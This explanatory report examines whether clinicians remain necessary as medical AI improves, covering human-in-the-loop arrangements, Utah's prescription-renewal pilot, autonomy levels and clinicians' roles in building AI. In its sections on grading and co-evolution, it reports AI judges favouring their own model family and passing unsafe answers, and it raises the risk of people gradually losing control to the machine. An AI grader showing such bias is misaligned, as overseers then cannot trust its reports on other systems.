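# Human–AI hybridisation in medicine and whether clinicians remain necessary as AI improves

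## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop of medical AI?

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does part of a clinician's work, such as reading a scan, estimating a patient's risk of sepsis or renewing a prescription. A clinician is a doctor, nurse, pharmacist or other licensed health professional. Clinicians have used computerized decision support since the 1970s, as Peng Liu and colleagues note in a paper excerpted in HIFA's *Generative AI and the clinical encounter* (2026), a post on a health-information forum. For most of that time, the software made calculations or gave warnings, and a person took any next step. Current systems can also write the order, message the patient and start a series of further steps.

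Human–AI hybridisation in medicine means having clinicians and AI systems work together. People disagree about whether clinicians will remain necessary as the systems improve. Many official answers rely on the phrase "human in the loop", which the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional society, describes in its *Proposed Policy Positions* as "widely endorsed but poorly defined".

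### One prescription, four arrangements

In a hypothetical case, a woman who has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for three years is about to run out and needs a renewal. Her tablet calls for a yearly blood test of kidney function, and her last test was fourteen months ago. Unlike a refill, a renewal generally requires authorization from a licensed prescriber, which a pharmacist typically cannot give, as Tanner explains in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026). The work is often clerical, but the US consumer group Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that a renewal can depend on whether the patient's condition has changed, laboratory tests are overdue, side effects have appeared, or a newly added medicine interacts with the old one.

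When a patient asks to renew a prescription, the software might only inform the doctor, showing her the date of the last test and the list of current medicines and leaving her to decide what to do. It might advise her to renew for one month and order the test, though she still has to write the prescription. It might prepare the order, filling in the drug, dose, quantity and pharmacy, and hold it until she confirms. Or it might act within limits, comparing the request with rules that physicians wrote in advance. It then sends the prescription to the pharmacy if the case fits the rules, and refers the case to a person if, for example, a test is overdue.

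A human is in the loop when a person must approve each AI output before it takes effect. This is the case as long as the software only informs, advises or prepares. Software that acts within limits is autonomous clinical AI, which means that it carries out a clinical act without a clinician approving that case. Physicians may still have written every rule that the software applies, and a doctor may review a sample of the previous day's prescription renewals each morning, with the power to stop the system. That doctor is on the loop, which means that the AI acts by itself while a person monitors it, audits samples and can intervene. AMIA's diagram *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible* uses the label "human out of the loop" for AI that decides and acts with no human review.

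*From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhai, 2026) uses the terms differently. It proposes an "AI Resident" that prepares packages of low-risk work for a clinician to review, and describes this supervision as human on the loop. However, a clinician who must approve each package would be in the loop by the definition above.

The US state of Utah is testing several of these arrangements on one product. Since January 2026, people there have been able to request renewals of about 190 medicines from Doctronic, an AI service, for $4 each. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a design in which the company's physicians must check 250 requests for each group of medicines before any prescription is sent out. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions are sent. From then on, the software handles requests alone unless its escalation rules require a clinician to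 see one. Tanner reported that in early November 2026 the pilot was still in its initial phase, with a licensed practitioner authorizing every request.

Every prescription carries a physician's name. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a physician approves each one "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set". The patient can therefore tell from the name who is accountable, but not whether anybody looked at her case.

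People disagree about what counts as meaningful human review, and Utah officials have drafted an unusually strict definition. Their draft bill of November 24, 2026, summarized in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), defines it as a licensed provider's evaluation of the specific output for the specific individual, before it reaches the patient, with authority to change or reject it. The definition excludes checking a sample, checking after the output has reached the patient, and confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete. It also excludes approval by default, where an output takes effect unless a clinician objects, and any review by someone too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to judge the individual case. A doctor who confirms four hundred prepared renewals in an hour is formally in the loop, but under this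 definition she has reviewed none of them. This is usually called nominal oversight, meaning review that the rules require and the records show, but that hardly ever changes the outcome.

### The autonomy gradient

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR), November 2026) proposes five levels of clinical autonomy, from A0 to A4. The four arrangements correspond closely to the lower part of this scale. The levels apply to the woman's tablets roughly as follows.

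| Level | Liu and Liu's name | What the software does | Who authorizes this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows the last blood test and the current medicines | The doctor, who decides and writes the order |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends a one-month renewal and a blood test | The doctor, who decides and writes the order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Writes the order and holds it | The doctor, who confirms the finished order |
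| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Sends the renewal if the case fits preset limits | Nobody at the time; physicians set the limits earlier |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manages her blood pressure over months, changing the dose as readings change | Nobody at the time |

One of the two most important boundaries lies between A1 and A2. Liu and Liu call it the action-enablement boundary, where the software begins to prepare actions that a computer can execute. From A2 onward, they require explicit, informed authorization of each case before release. The doctor has the last word at both levels, but her effort goes into different tasks. At A1 she has to write the prescription herself, so if she is distracted, none is produced. At A2 the prescription is already prepared and she can release it with one click, so the work is in finding a reason to refuse.

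The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. From A3 onward, the software may execute an action without anyone authorizing it for that case at that time, so a human is no longer in the loop and can at most be on the loop.

The levels apply to a task and an action together within a particular workflow, not to a product. A renewal service could operate at A3 for an unchanged blood-pressure tablet and at A1 for a change of dose. Utah's pilots already make this distinction, since a new prescription or a different dose must come from a licensed physician. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose dividing the work by patient instead, with the same algorithm acting alone on a subset of cases and supporting the clinician on the others. Either way, there may be no single answer to whether a product is autonomous.

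The level depends on who holds the authority to execute and whether a human authorizes the case. Liu and Liu record separately how strongly the output influences the decision, how far its effects reach in time and whether its scope can adapt. This keeps the scale usable, but it means that a system whose advice every doctor follows still sits at A1. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* notes that a nominally advisory recommendation can carry great weight when clinicians routinely defer to it or when the institution makes deviation difficult. The level therefore describes formal authority, and finding out who decides in practice requires observation.

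*Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* describes an earlier scale of this kind, the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level classification of automation. At level 5 the machine carries out its preferred action if the user approves, at level 6 the user has a set time to veto it, and at level 10 the machine acts without informing anyone. A recent paper, *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, proposes a scale for that field. The JMIR gradient is also a proposal rather than a standard, and Liu and Liu, who proposed it, want independent tests of whether different people would classify the same system alike.

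Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional, and think that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks. One way to decide, described in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, is to break a workflow into tasks and rate each by its clinical risk, how easily someone can verify the output, how urgent it is and how much it depends on a physician's knowledge of the context. Tasks that involve high-stakes judgement or possibly irreversible harm stay with the physician.

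### Checking a case and directing the system

Besides approving or rejecting a system's outputs, humans also direct the system: they choose the problems it works on, set the standards it must meet and decide when and how it changes. For prescription renewals, somebody decided that the task was worth automating and chose which medicines to include, and somebody has to decide whether a fourteen-month-old kidney test is too old.

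AMIA splits "the loop" into four, the first for checking AI and the other three for directing it. In the clinical loop, a clinician at the point of care receives an output and accepts, modifies or overrides it. In the design loop, clinicians and patients help build and refine the tool. The governance loop covers which tools an institution deploys, who approves them, on what evidence and with what trade-offs. In the learning loop, people monitor the tool after deployment, detect drift (a gradual change in how well it performs) and manage updates. AMIA holds that a clinician's checks are not a sufficient safeguard by themselves, partly because a clinician sees little of the system in any one encounter.

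Changes to the Doctronic agreement show the difference between reviewing individual prescriptions and setting the rules for the system. Originally, the pilot could advance to its second phase once it had filled 250 prescriptions in total. Under the revised terms, each group of medicines needs 250 of its own, so easy renewals in one group no longer count toward another. The revision also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative in some headache remedies, and flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms. A physician reviewing individual renewals might have noticed a reason for either change, but could not have made it by approving or rejecting them.

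*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction from the history of the metaphor. It traces the loop to the control of remote machines, where information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions return to the moving parts, so a person can be part of the circuit. It finds no such return path in systems that issue decisions about people. In its view, the closest equivalent is a learning process in which human feedback improves the model, but that process does not provide oversight of decisions. It advises anyone who encounters the phrase "human in the loop" to ask whether the human takes part in learning or in decisions, and what effect the human has. This is good advice, although directing a system involves more than giving it feedback. A doctor who labels ten thousand scans for a developer teaches the model a great deal but may have no say over what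 it is for.

A person may therefore be unnecessary for reviewing a system's individual decisions but still needed to direct the system. Suppose trials showed that the software renewed prescriptions as safely as physicians did, and that physicians who reviewed its renewals almost never improved them. There would then be little reason, at least on grounds of accuracy, to review each renewal. Someone might still need to decide which drugs the software may renew and what to do when a new safety warning appears. Conversely, a hospital may depend on its doctors to catch a purchased tool's errors while giving them no influence over its design. The claim that directing a system will always require a clinician, or even a human, needs separate evidence, which experiments on case review cannot supply.

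These roles overlap, however. Utah's 250 reviews per group protect the patients whose cases are reviewed, and they also test the software, which must reach a set rate of agreement with the reviewing clinicians before it may advance. If case review stops, whoever directs the system loses that source of information and needs another, such as sample audits or data on patient outcomes.

### What can go right or wrong between clinician and machine

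Complementarity means that a human–AI team does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. A doctor who improves with the AI's help but still does worse than the AI alone does not meet this standard.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong, as when the doctor misses the overdue test and confirms a full year's renewal that the software prepared. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice when it is right. A warning that makes doctors more suspicious could therefore reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion.

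Deskilling means losing a skill because a machine now does the task. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from "never-skilling", in which clinicians who train with AI from the start may never acquire the skill.

### The main positions

Advocates of co-evolution, among them the computer scientist Kirill Krinkin and colleagues, want clinicians and AI systems to keep learning from and changing each other. They describe this as a form of hybrid intelligence, in which people and machines together reach goals that neither reaches alone. Medical associations mostly prefer the term "augmented intelligence", meaning AI that supports physicians and leaves them in charge. When the American Medical Association adopted new policies in June 2026, its chief executive, John Whyte, said that AI "cannot replace physician judgment" (Physicians Practice, *AMA adopts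 new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026). The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) requires a licensed physician to review all AI outputs before they affect care, and calls for physicians to take part throughout development. It also accepts that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently under human accountability, which is hard to reconcile with requiring a physician to review everything. Supporters of autonomous care, whose case a 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA* presented to physicians, reply that where software outperforms doctors, a compulsory human check harms patients by delaying treatment or introducing errors. These positions conflict most over whether clinicians must check what AI does. There is more room for agreement that clinicians should direct it, since one can want software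 to renew prescriptions unaided and still want clinicians to decide which prescriptions those should be.

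## Why do some researchers say medical AI must evolve together with its clinicians?

The case for co-evolution began as a claim about artificial intelligence in general, with medicine as its worked example. In *Co-evolutionary hybrid intelligence*, Krinkin, Shichkina and Ignatyev (2021) asked how to build "strong" AI, which they defined as a system that can formalize its own tasks, identify causes and carry knowledge from one field to another. They concluded that only people and machines evolving together could do this.

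### The argument in five premises

The paper is four pages long, appeared more than a year before ChatGPT, and does not lay out its reasoning formally. The following is a rough reconstruction.

1. The human body, like the climate or an economy, is too complex for people to model unaided. AI that learns only from data cannot model it either, because nobody can collect enough data, training takes huge amounts of computing power and energy, and the results come without explanations.
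2. People cannot create anything that exceeds their own cognitive abilities. A good test of strong intelligence is therefore a real problem that human intelligence has failed to solve, rather than an artificial examination.
3. While such a problem remains open, human and machine each hold part of the knowledge about it and part of the ability to interpret that knowledge.
4. To establish that a solution has solved the problem, a human must have taken part in defining the problem, must intend to solve it and must have an idea of how to evaluate the result.
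5. If people lose any of these abilities, nobody can establish that the problem is solved, and the solution is meaningless.

These researchers therefore conclude that strong AI can only be hybrid. Human intelligence must develop in step with the machine's, and people must still be able to understand the machine's part.

The human capacity in the fourth premise is called "subjectness", a word close in meaning to "agency". In the case of the woman renewing her blood-pressure tablets, it would mean that somebody decides her blood pressure is a problem, wants to control it, and knows what reading would count as success.

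Krinkin, Shichkina and Ignatyev restated their case in *Co-evolutionary hybrid intelligence is a key concept for the world intellectualization* (2022), written for the journal *Kybernetes*. They wrote that AI developers had "come to a dead end", and predicted resistance from people who had invested in data-driven methods. They also changed the argument in one respect, perhaps unintentionally. They wanted joint intelligence to grow without either the human or the machine losing its subjectness, which implies that machines can have subjectness too. If machines can, the claim that humans must supply the aims needs further support.

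### Where the idea came from

Much of this argument goes back to the engineer Douglas Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force's research office. Engelbart treated a trained person and their tools, language and methods as a single system. He thought engineers should improve the whole system rather than its parts in isolation.

Engelbart's example was an imaginary typewriter with a pen-like reader that could copy any printed line into a new draft. Its owner would begin to write differently, putting down ideas in any order and rearranging them later. Easier revision would also let her attempt more complicated arguments and keep more elaborate files. He argued that a change in one capability can spread in this way, up and down through all the others. He expected the system's work of understanding and solving problems to remain subject to "human motivation,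 purpose, and will", rather than to goals chosen by the machine.

Krinkin's group took the term "hybrid intelligence" from *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence*, in which Akata, Balliet and colleagues (2020) wanted AI to augment people instead of replacing them. They set four research challenges, which were to build systems that collaborate with people, adapt to them, behave responsibly and explain themselves. They also pointed out that adaptation can conflict with safety because a system that keeps learning may learn something undesirable, so its designers need to constrain what it can change.

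One of their examples is a robot dog that stays with a teenage leukaemia patient in hospital. The dog answers simple questions about diet and the day's schedule by itself and sends harder medical questions to a suitable member of staff. It also monitors the patient's mood and advises the specialists. So even in this founding document, hybrid intelligence did not require a human in the loop for everything.

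Krinkin and colleagues added two requirements to this definition, co-evolution and interoperability. Interoperability means that the systems involved, human or artificial, can exchange knowledge and use it correctly to solve the problem. The researchers considered the lack of interoperability between physicians and medical software one of the main problems in applied medicine.

### The medical cycle

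These researchers propose a cycle as a remedy and illustrate it with a non-invasive device, developed at Saint Petersburg Electrotechnical University, that measures involuntary limb movements. The system built around the device was meant to assess stress.

The cycle starts with raw data about a patient, such as images, X-rays or, for the limb device, signals from the moving limb. Specialists label what they can, and the system trains on the labelled data. It also looks for features that people cannot classify. The limb device's software plots the movements and picks out fragments that are characteristic of a person under certain conditions or with a neurological disease.

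At this point the system has found a pattern but has not established what it means. Specialists examine the fragments and link them to stages of the disease, periods of treatment and the patient's physiology. They adjust the treatment and may develop new ways to diagnose the disease. Their descriptions then become new labels, and the system retrains on them. The cycle begins again, and the system can now look for finer distinctions.

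Suppose the software isolates a short burst of tremor that appears in only some recordings. Neurologists notice that the patients in those recordings were all close to their next dose of medicine. They name the pattern and mark it wherever it occurs. The retrained system can now separate this tremor from others, and the neurologists have a new concept. Co-evolution differs from ordinary labelling in that the doctors learn as well as the model.

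The paper gives no number of patients, no measure of accuracy and no comparison with doctors or software working alone, so its example illustrates how co-evolution might work but is not evidence that it does. The paper also does not discuss a weakness in the cycle. In the second round, specialists label the data after seeing the machine's findings, so their labels are no longer independent of it. If the tremor was an artefact of the sensor, a persuasive plot could still lead the neurologists to name it, and retraining would then make the system more confident about it.

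A similar loop already operates on online platforms. *Human-AI Coevolution (Abstract Reprint)* describes how people's choices supply the data that train recommendation systems, which in turn shape people's later choices. This kind of co-evolution happens to people whether or not it improves anything. To know whether a medical version is making progress, researchers need to test it against evidence from outside the loop, such as whether patients whose treatment changed did better than those whose treatment did not.

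### What the 2022 design added

In *Cognitive Architecture for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Intelligence*, Krinkin and Shichkina (2022) turned the idea into an outline for software. A cognitive architecture is a design for a system that reproduces mental functions such as perception, memory and planning. Krinkin and Shichkina surveyed existing designs and found that very few explicitly included interaction with people. Their own design treats the human as both a component of the system and someone who acts on it.

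One part of the design captures tacit skill, meaning skill that people cannot put into words. The researchers note that a radiologist cannot accurately describe the order in which she works through X-rays to test a possible diagnosis. A module would therefore observe her work over a long period and extract the pattern. With observations from many radiologists, it could help train newcomers.

Another part of the design monitors the person's condition, because people tire and make more mistakes under stress. The design therefore has sensors for the person as well as for whatever the system controls. The signals could include heart and brain activity, temperature, blood pressure and scores on psychological tests. The paper acknowledges that in most production settings nobody can take invasive measurements or stop work for a test.

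The monitoring matters because the design can move tasks between human and machine. The authors think either can search, classify and pick out features. A person who starts out noticeably better than the machine may become worse than it after many hours, and the system should then give the task to the machine. In a hospital, a radiologist might read the difficult scans during the day, while software takes over some of them late in a night shift.

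This makes the design more practical but weakens the case for a permanent human role. If tasks go to whoever performs them better, a machine that outperforms a rested radiologist will keep the task all day. Recording her tacit skill could help the machine reach that level sooner. The researchers would have to answer that some abilities are not interchangeable. They believed this about creating new symbols and concepts, because they knew of no software that could build a meaningful symbolic system without human help. But that claim was about the technology of 2022 and could become outdated. The next section considers whether AI can now take over the work that clinicians contribute to development.

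### The authors' own warnings

Advocates of co-evolution acknowledge that it carries risks. Krinkin and colleagues warned that the machine's role in the partnership could grow until it became the "defining dominant". People who hand over functions they cannot perform themselves risk losing control gradually, first over a particular decision and eventually over strategic goals and the "taboos" the system must not break. They compared the relationship they want to that of a captain and a helmsman, and thought that humans could lose control even by treating the machine as an equal in final decisions.

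The paper acknowledges a difficulty in its own proposal. People have to give the algorithms more autonomy to make them more powerful, yet people are also supposed to remain in unconditional charge. The paper does not resolve this. It expresses doubt that universal principles could, and calls for detailed study of specific systems in specific settings.

They also warned of deskilling, which they call cognitive degradation. Their argument depends on people who can still define problems and check answers. If working with AI erodes those abilities, co-evolution destroys what, in their view, gives its results meaning. A later section examines the evidence on clinicians' skills.

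### How the premises have held up

The premise about data-centred AI no longer holds up well. Krinkin and Shichkina listed among its faults a narrow field of application and an inability to transfer what a network had learned to another domain. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes how Rubinstein ran his own check of the proof with Claude Code on university servers and used Claude and two other companies' models to write a long guide to it. The Claude models, which learned mainly from data, thus helped with number theory, computer administration and explanatory prose.

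Some of the complaints have held up better. Training still takes enormous computing power, and some medical problems still have little data to train on. Medical Republic's *'Co-intelligence' approach urged as AI reshapes medical research* describes a recent version of the argument for medical research, whose advocates give rare diseases as their leading example. Hospitals use neural networks that have no explanatory component, so the 2022 paper's statement that such networks cannot be used in medicine reads better as a demand than as a description.

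The *Kybernetes* paper's claim that people cannot create anything beyond their own cognitive abilities was already doubtful when it was made. The same paper acknowledged that AI outperformed people at games, speech recognition and extracting patterns from data. The claim may have referred only to general intelligence, but the paper's benchmark was a problem that human intelligence could not solve, and mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years.

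A defender could fairly reply that Alpöge and Claude were a hybrid. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* article that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October 2026, most from a single prompt. The October results are much harder to describe as co-evolution, because in most cases people supplied little more than a question.

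The premise that human and machine each hold part of the knowledge is sounder, but it can stop being true as work on a problem progresses. In the limb example, the software had the fragments and the neurologists knew the stages of the disease. If the hospital had given the software the patients' full records, the software might have found the connection by itself.

### Checking an answer without matching the solver

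Krinkin and colleagues wanted human intelligence to keep pace with machine intelligence because they thought people could not otherwise accept that a problem was solved. This argument fails because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it.

Alpöge published his proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers generally do the checking because there are so many steps. Alpöge's proof has about 17 million lines, and he said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

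One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the intended statement, and several separately written programs had checked the logic. Two of those programs have been formally proven never to accept a false proof. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, 265 pages long in its second version, still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. Mathematicians therefore knew that the proof was correct well before they could follow it. Comprehension is valuable for other reasons, but this case also counts against requiring that the machine's part remain comprehensible.

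They did need to know what the problem was. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that had already written a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this statement, and the checkers compared the new proof with it. Without that step, a computer might have certified a valid proof of a different statement. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of mathematics that AI has translated into Lean, warns that people still need to verify whether each formal statement matches the original. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run some tests before trusting AI-written Lean code.

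Medicine has no equivalent of Lean, the program that checks mathematical proofs. No program can deduce from first principles that a treatment will help a patient, but researchers can test a machine's recommendation by randomly assigning patients to the recommended treatment or the usual one and counting how many recover in each group. They do not need to understand why the recommended treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it acts.

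A trial is a weaker check than a proof. It takes time, can miss rare harms, and gives an average that may not hold for an individual patient. It also measures only what its designers chose to measure. Suppose a system adjusts doses of blood-pressure medicine and the trial records only blood pressure. The system could fully succeed by the trial's measure while leaving elderly patients so dizzy that they fall. More data on blood pressure would not reveal the mistake, because the mistake was to measure only blood pressure.

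### Aims, criteria and individual cases

Only the part of the argument about subjectness holds up, and it needs to be weakened. Without aims and a way to judge results, nobody would have good grounds for using a treatment. But "meaningless" is too strong for a solution that nobody can check, because a treatment can keep people alive even if nobody was able to define success in advance.

This differs from the more familiar argument that people must stay involved because AI makes mistakes. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (Kashima, Oyama and colleagues, 2022), for example, says that medical diagnostics needs human teaching, judgement and feedback at important points, because AI decisions always contain errors and lives are at stake. That argument weakens if AI comes to make fewer errors than the people correcting it. The argument from subjectness would still hold, because even a perfectly accurate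 system would need someone to say what it should be accurate about.

This argument supports human involvement, but it does not show that the humans must be doctors. The woman with the blood-pressure tablets may be the best judge of how much dizziness she will accept for a lower risk of stroke. Regulators, health services and patients' families also have a say in what medicine is for. Clinicians have a strong claim to take part because they know which aims are achievable and how a measurement can mislead, but the 2021 paper does not defend this extra premise about expertise.

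Subjectness also doesn't require a doctor to approve every case. In the cycle the researchers describe, specialists label data, interpret patterns and invent concepts, none of which requires a human in the loop for each case. The researchers also distinguish particular decisions from strategic goals when they warn about losing control. They would probably still object to handing over individual decisions, since they were uneasy about even sharing them equally. But they would need a different reason, such as evidence that a doctor's approval improves the decisions.

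Their best reply is that medical aims can change. The Riemann hypothesis has meant the same thing since 1859, so people could state it once and leave the search for a proof to a machine. The neurologists in the limb example did not know beforehand which movements would matter, and what they learned could change how they divide the disease into stages and therefore what counts as improvement. People who set such criteria have to keep seeing patients and studying what the system finds. They could do this with a well-chosen sample of cases, including those where the system's assessment of whether the treatment worked differs from the patient's.

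## Which parts of developing a medical AI still need clinicians?

To develop a clinical AI system, people have to choose a problem, label data, define a good answer, grade the system's outputs, find its failures after launch and decide what to change. Clinicians have contributed to all of this work, and software now does a growing share of it.

Published guidance on where clinicians should take part has gaps. *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation* (Evans, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 frameworks for systems that learn from patient data. Nine had no recommendations about healthcare practitioners. Most of the others treated practitioners as users of the finished tool, and fewer treated them as experts who could guide its development. None suggested involving them in preparing the data or in monitoring the system after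 launch.

### Choosing the problem

Clinicians know which decisions are difficult and whether anyone could act on a prediction in time. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, a guide for hospitals that want to predict lung complications around surgery, recommends that clinicians decide which complications are worth addressing. It also advises against choosing a model on accuracy alone if staff would struggle to collect its inputs or could not use its output.

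A badly chosen target can harm patients even when the model predicts it accurately. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) examines an algorithm that US health systems used to pick people for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict future costs as a stand-in for illness. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores, which made them less likely to be picked. Researchers exposed the problem by comparing the scores with measures of patients' health, which took data analysis as much as bedside experience.

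Software can now suggest problems too. The *GIN‐McMaster Guideline Development Checklist Extension for Integrating Artificial Intelligence* covers the use of AI to draft questions for a clinical guideline and identify health outcomes to consider. Under the checklist, guideline groups should record their prompts and document any use of AI to find out what patients value, since the tools may underrepresent some patient groups. Guideline groups therefore no longer need a clinician to draft candidate questions, but someone still has to choose among them.

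The choice of problem may depend on who makes it. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians valued new insights that fitted the situation in front of them, while the developers prioritised performance metrics. Sixteen interviews are too few to establish how common this difference is, but a team of only developers could easily pick a problem because it is easy to score.

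### Labelling the data

Some systems never needed clinicians to label anything. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a surgical risk calculator that the American College of Surgeons built from the records of 1.4 million patients. The records already showed which patients had died or had complications, so developers could compare each prediction with what happened.

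Other tasks have no recorded outcome, so experts have to supply the answer. One model for diabetic eye disease learned from 128,175 graded photographs of the retina, and its developers tested it against the majority decision of at least seven ophthalmologists. In cancer care, physicians annotate mutations and collect the relevant studies by hand. Mathes, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative framework on responsible AI in LLM-driven CDSS for precision oncology*, expect large language models (LLMs) to take over much of the work of turning doctors' letters and reports into structured data. Their demonstration was a thought experiment about one rare cancer, so it does not show how accurately the models would do this work.

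Clinicians also know why a record looks the way it does. A missing kidney test might mean that the patient forgot her appointment, that another hospital did the test, or that her doctor saw no need for it. A model that treats all three cases the same way could learn something false. This is one reason to agree with Evans and colleagues that clinicians should be involved in data preparation.

### Writing the standard of a good answer

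A patient's question can have many good answers, whereas a photograph of a retina can have one agreed label. Developers therefore score answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that each earn or lose points. If the woman with the blood-pressure tablets asked a chatbot whether she could keep taking them, a rubric might give points for telling her to book the overdue kidney test and deduct points for telling her to stop the tablets at once.

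The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries and covered 26 specialties, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Evolution of Health Care AI Benchmarking*. They helped define the criteria, wrote rubrics and checked the automated grading against human judgement. There are 48,000 criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, and the model GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each one.

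OpenAI also tested whether physicians could write better answers than its models. With models from September 2024, physicians who edited the model's answer improved it, while physicians who wrote without AI scored lowest. The Decoder reports that by April 2025, unedited answers from the newer models, GPT-4.1 and o3, outscored the physicians' answers on the same test. National Law Review's *HealthBench* (2025) likewise reports that physicians could improve on the older models' answers but, unaided, did worse than the most advanced models.

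The size of the gap may be overstated. GPT-4.1 graded a set of answers that included its own, and Abou Mrad and colleagues note that AI graders are known to favour longer answers and answers from their own model family. A rubric with many items may also favour a long reply over the short one a busy doctor would write. But the direction of the change is probably real, because earlier results from the same kind of grading showed that physicians added something.

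Scores kept rising afterwards. In OpenAI's comparison of its models, GPT-4o scored 32.0%, o1 41.8%, o3 59.8% and GPT-5 with extended reasoning 67.2%. On a narrower set of criteria that at least two physicians had validated, GPT-4o already scored 88.7% and GPT-5 95.7%, and both models are now old.

The models thus wrote better answers than the physicians, but physicians still defined what a good answer was. OpenAI continued to rely on them for this when its researchers introduced HealthBench Professional in April 2026. The benchmark uses real conversations between clinicians and a model, including difficult cases. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), three or more physicians adjudicated every example over three phases of review.

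Models can draft rubrics as well. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite ClinAlign, a project that compared physician-revised rubrics with software-drafted ones, but only by their effect on benchmark scores. A benchmark cannot reveal a criterion that everybody forgot. They also warn that rubrics tend to narrow during development because teams keep the criteria that graders can apply reliably. Teams are likely to keep "explains the dose correctly" but may drop "notices that the patient is frightened".

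### Grading the outputs

Clinical AI now writes more than clinicians can grade. One company's documentation system drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week. Developers therefore use AI judges, models that grade another system's output against written criteria. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 as a judge agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another.

High average agreement with clinicians doesn't show that an AI judge can replace them, because the average can hide the errors that matter most. Abou Mrad and colleagues give an example of 100 notes, five of them unsafe. One judge passes every note, while another catches all five unsafe notes but wrongly rejects five safe ones. Both agree with the clinicians on 95 notes, but only the second would protect patients.

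Real judges have similar blind spots. In tests of eight judge designs, judges detected added or altered facts well, but they were only slightly better than chance at telling an intact note from one with a fact removed. For example, an AI scribe, which writes up consultations, might leave out that the doctor told a patient to seek emergency care if his chest pain returned. In a study of decision support for children's medicine, judges with a pass-or-fail instruction passed between 89% and 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. In an audit of three commercial scribes, rewording the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

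Clinicians are also an imperfect standard. When three academic urologists reviewed an AI auditor's warnings about 124 consultations, they reached only slight to fair agreement on which warnings were meaningful. Sometimes doctors disagree because one of them has made a mistake, and sometimes they reasonably disagree, for instance about how complete a note needs to be. Somebody has to determine which is the case. Once a criterion is settled, an AI judge can apply it to thousands of cases, but clinicians still have to grade a sample independently to find what it misses.

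### Training on AI feedback and self-play

Developers also use AI judges to train systems, a method known as AI feedback. The system writes several answers to the same question, the judge scores them, and training makes the system more likely to give answers like the high-scoring ones. No clinician needs to read the answers, although clinicians may have written the scoring criteria.

Self-play also removes clinicians and patients from the practice conversations. One copy of a model plays a patient with an invented medical history, and another plays the doctor. A critic model then comments on the consultation. The doctor model uses these comments to try again, and developers train the next version on the improved dialogues. Google researchers used this method for AMIE, a system for diagnostic conversations that they first described in 2024. Self-play can provide practice with rare diseases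 even when no patient who has one is available.

Self-play worked well in chess because the rules determine who has won. In a simulated medical conversation, a critic model judges the result, and it may make the same mistakes as the model it is judging. If the models have not learned that elderly patients often fail to mention dizziness, the simulated patients will report it too readily, and the model playing the doctor may never learn to ask about it. More simulated practice would not correct this, but real consultations could.

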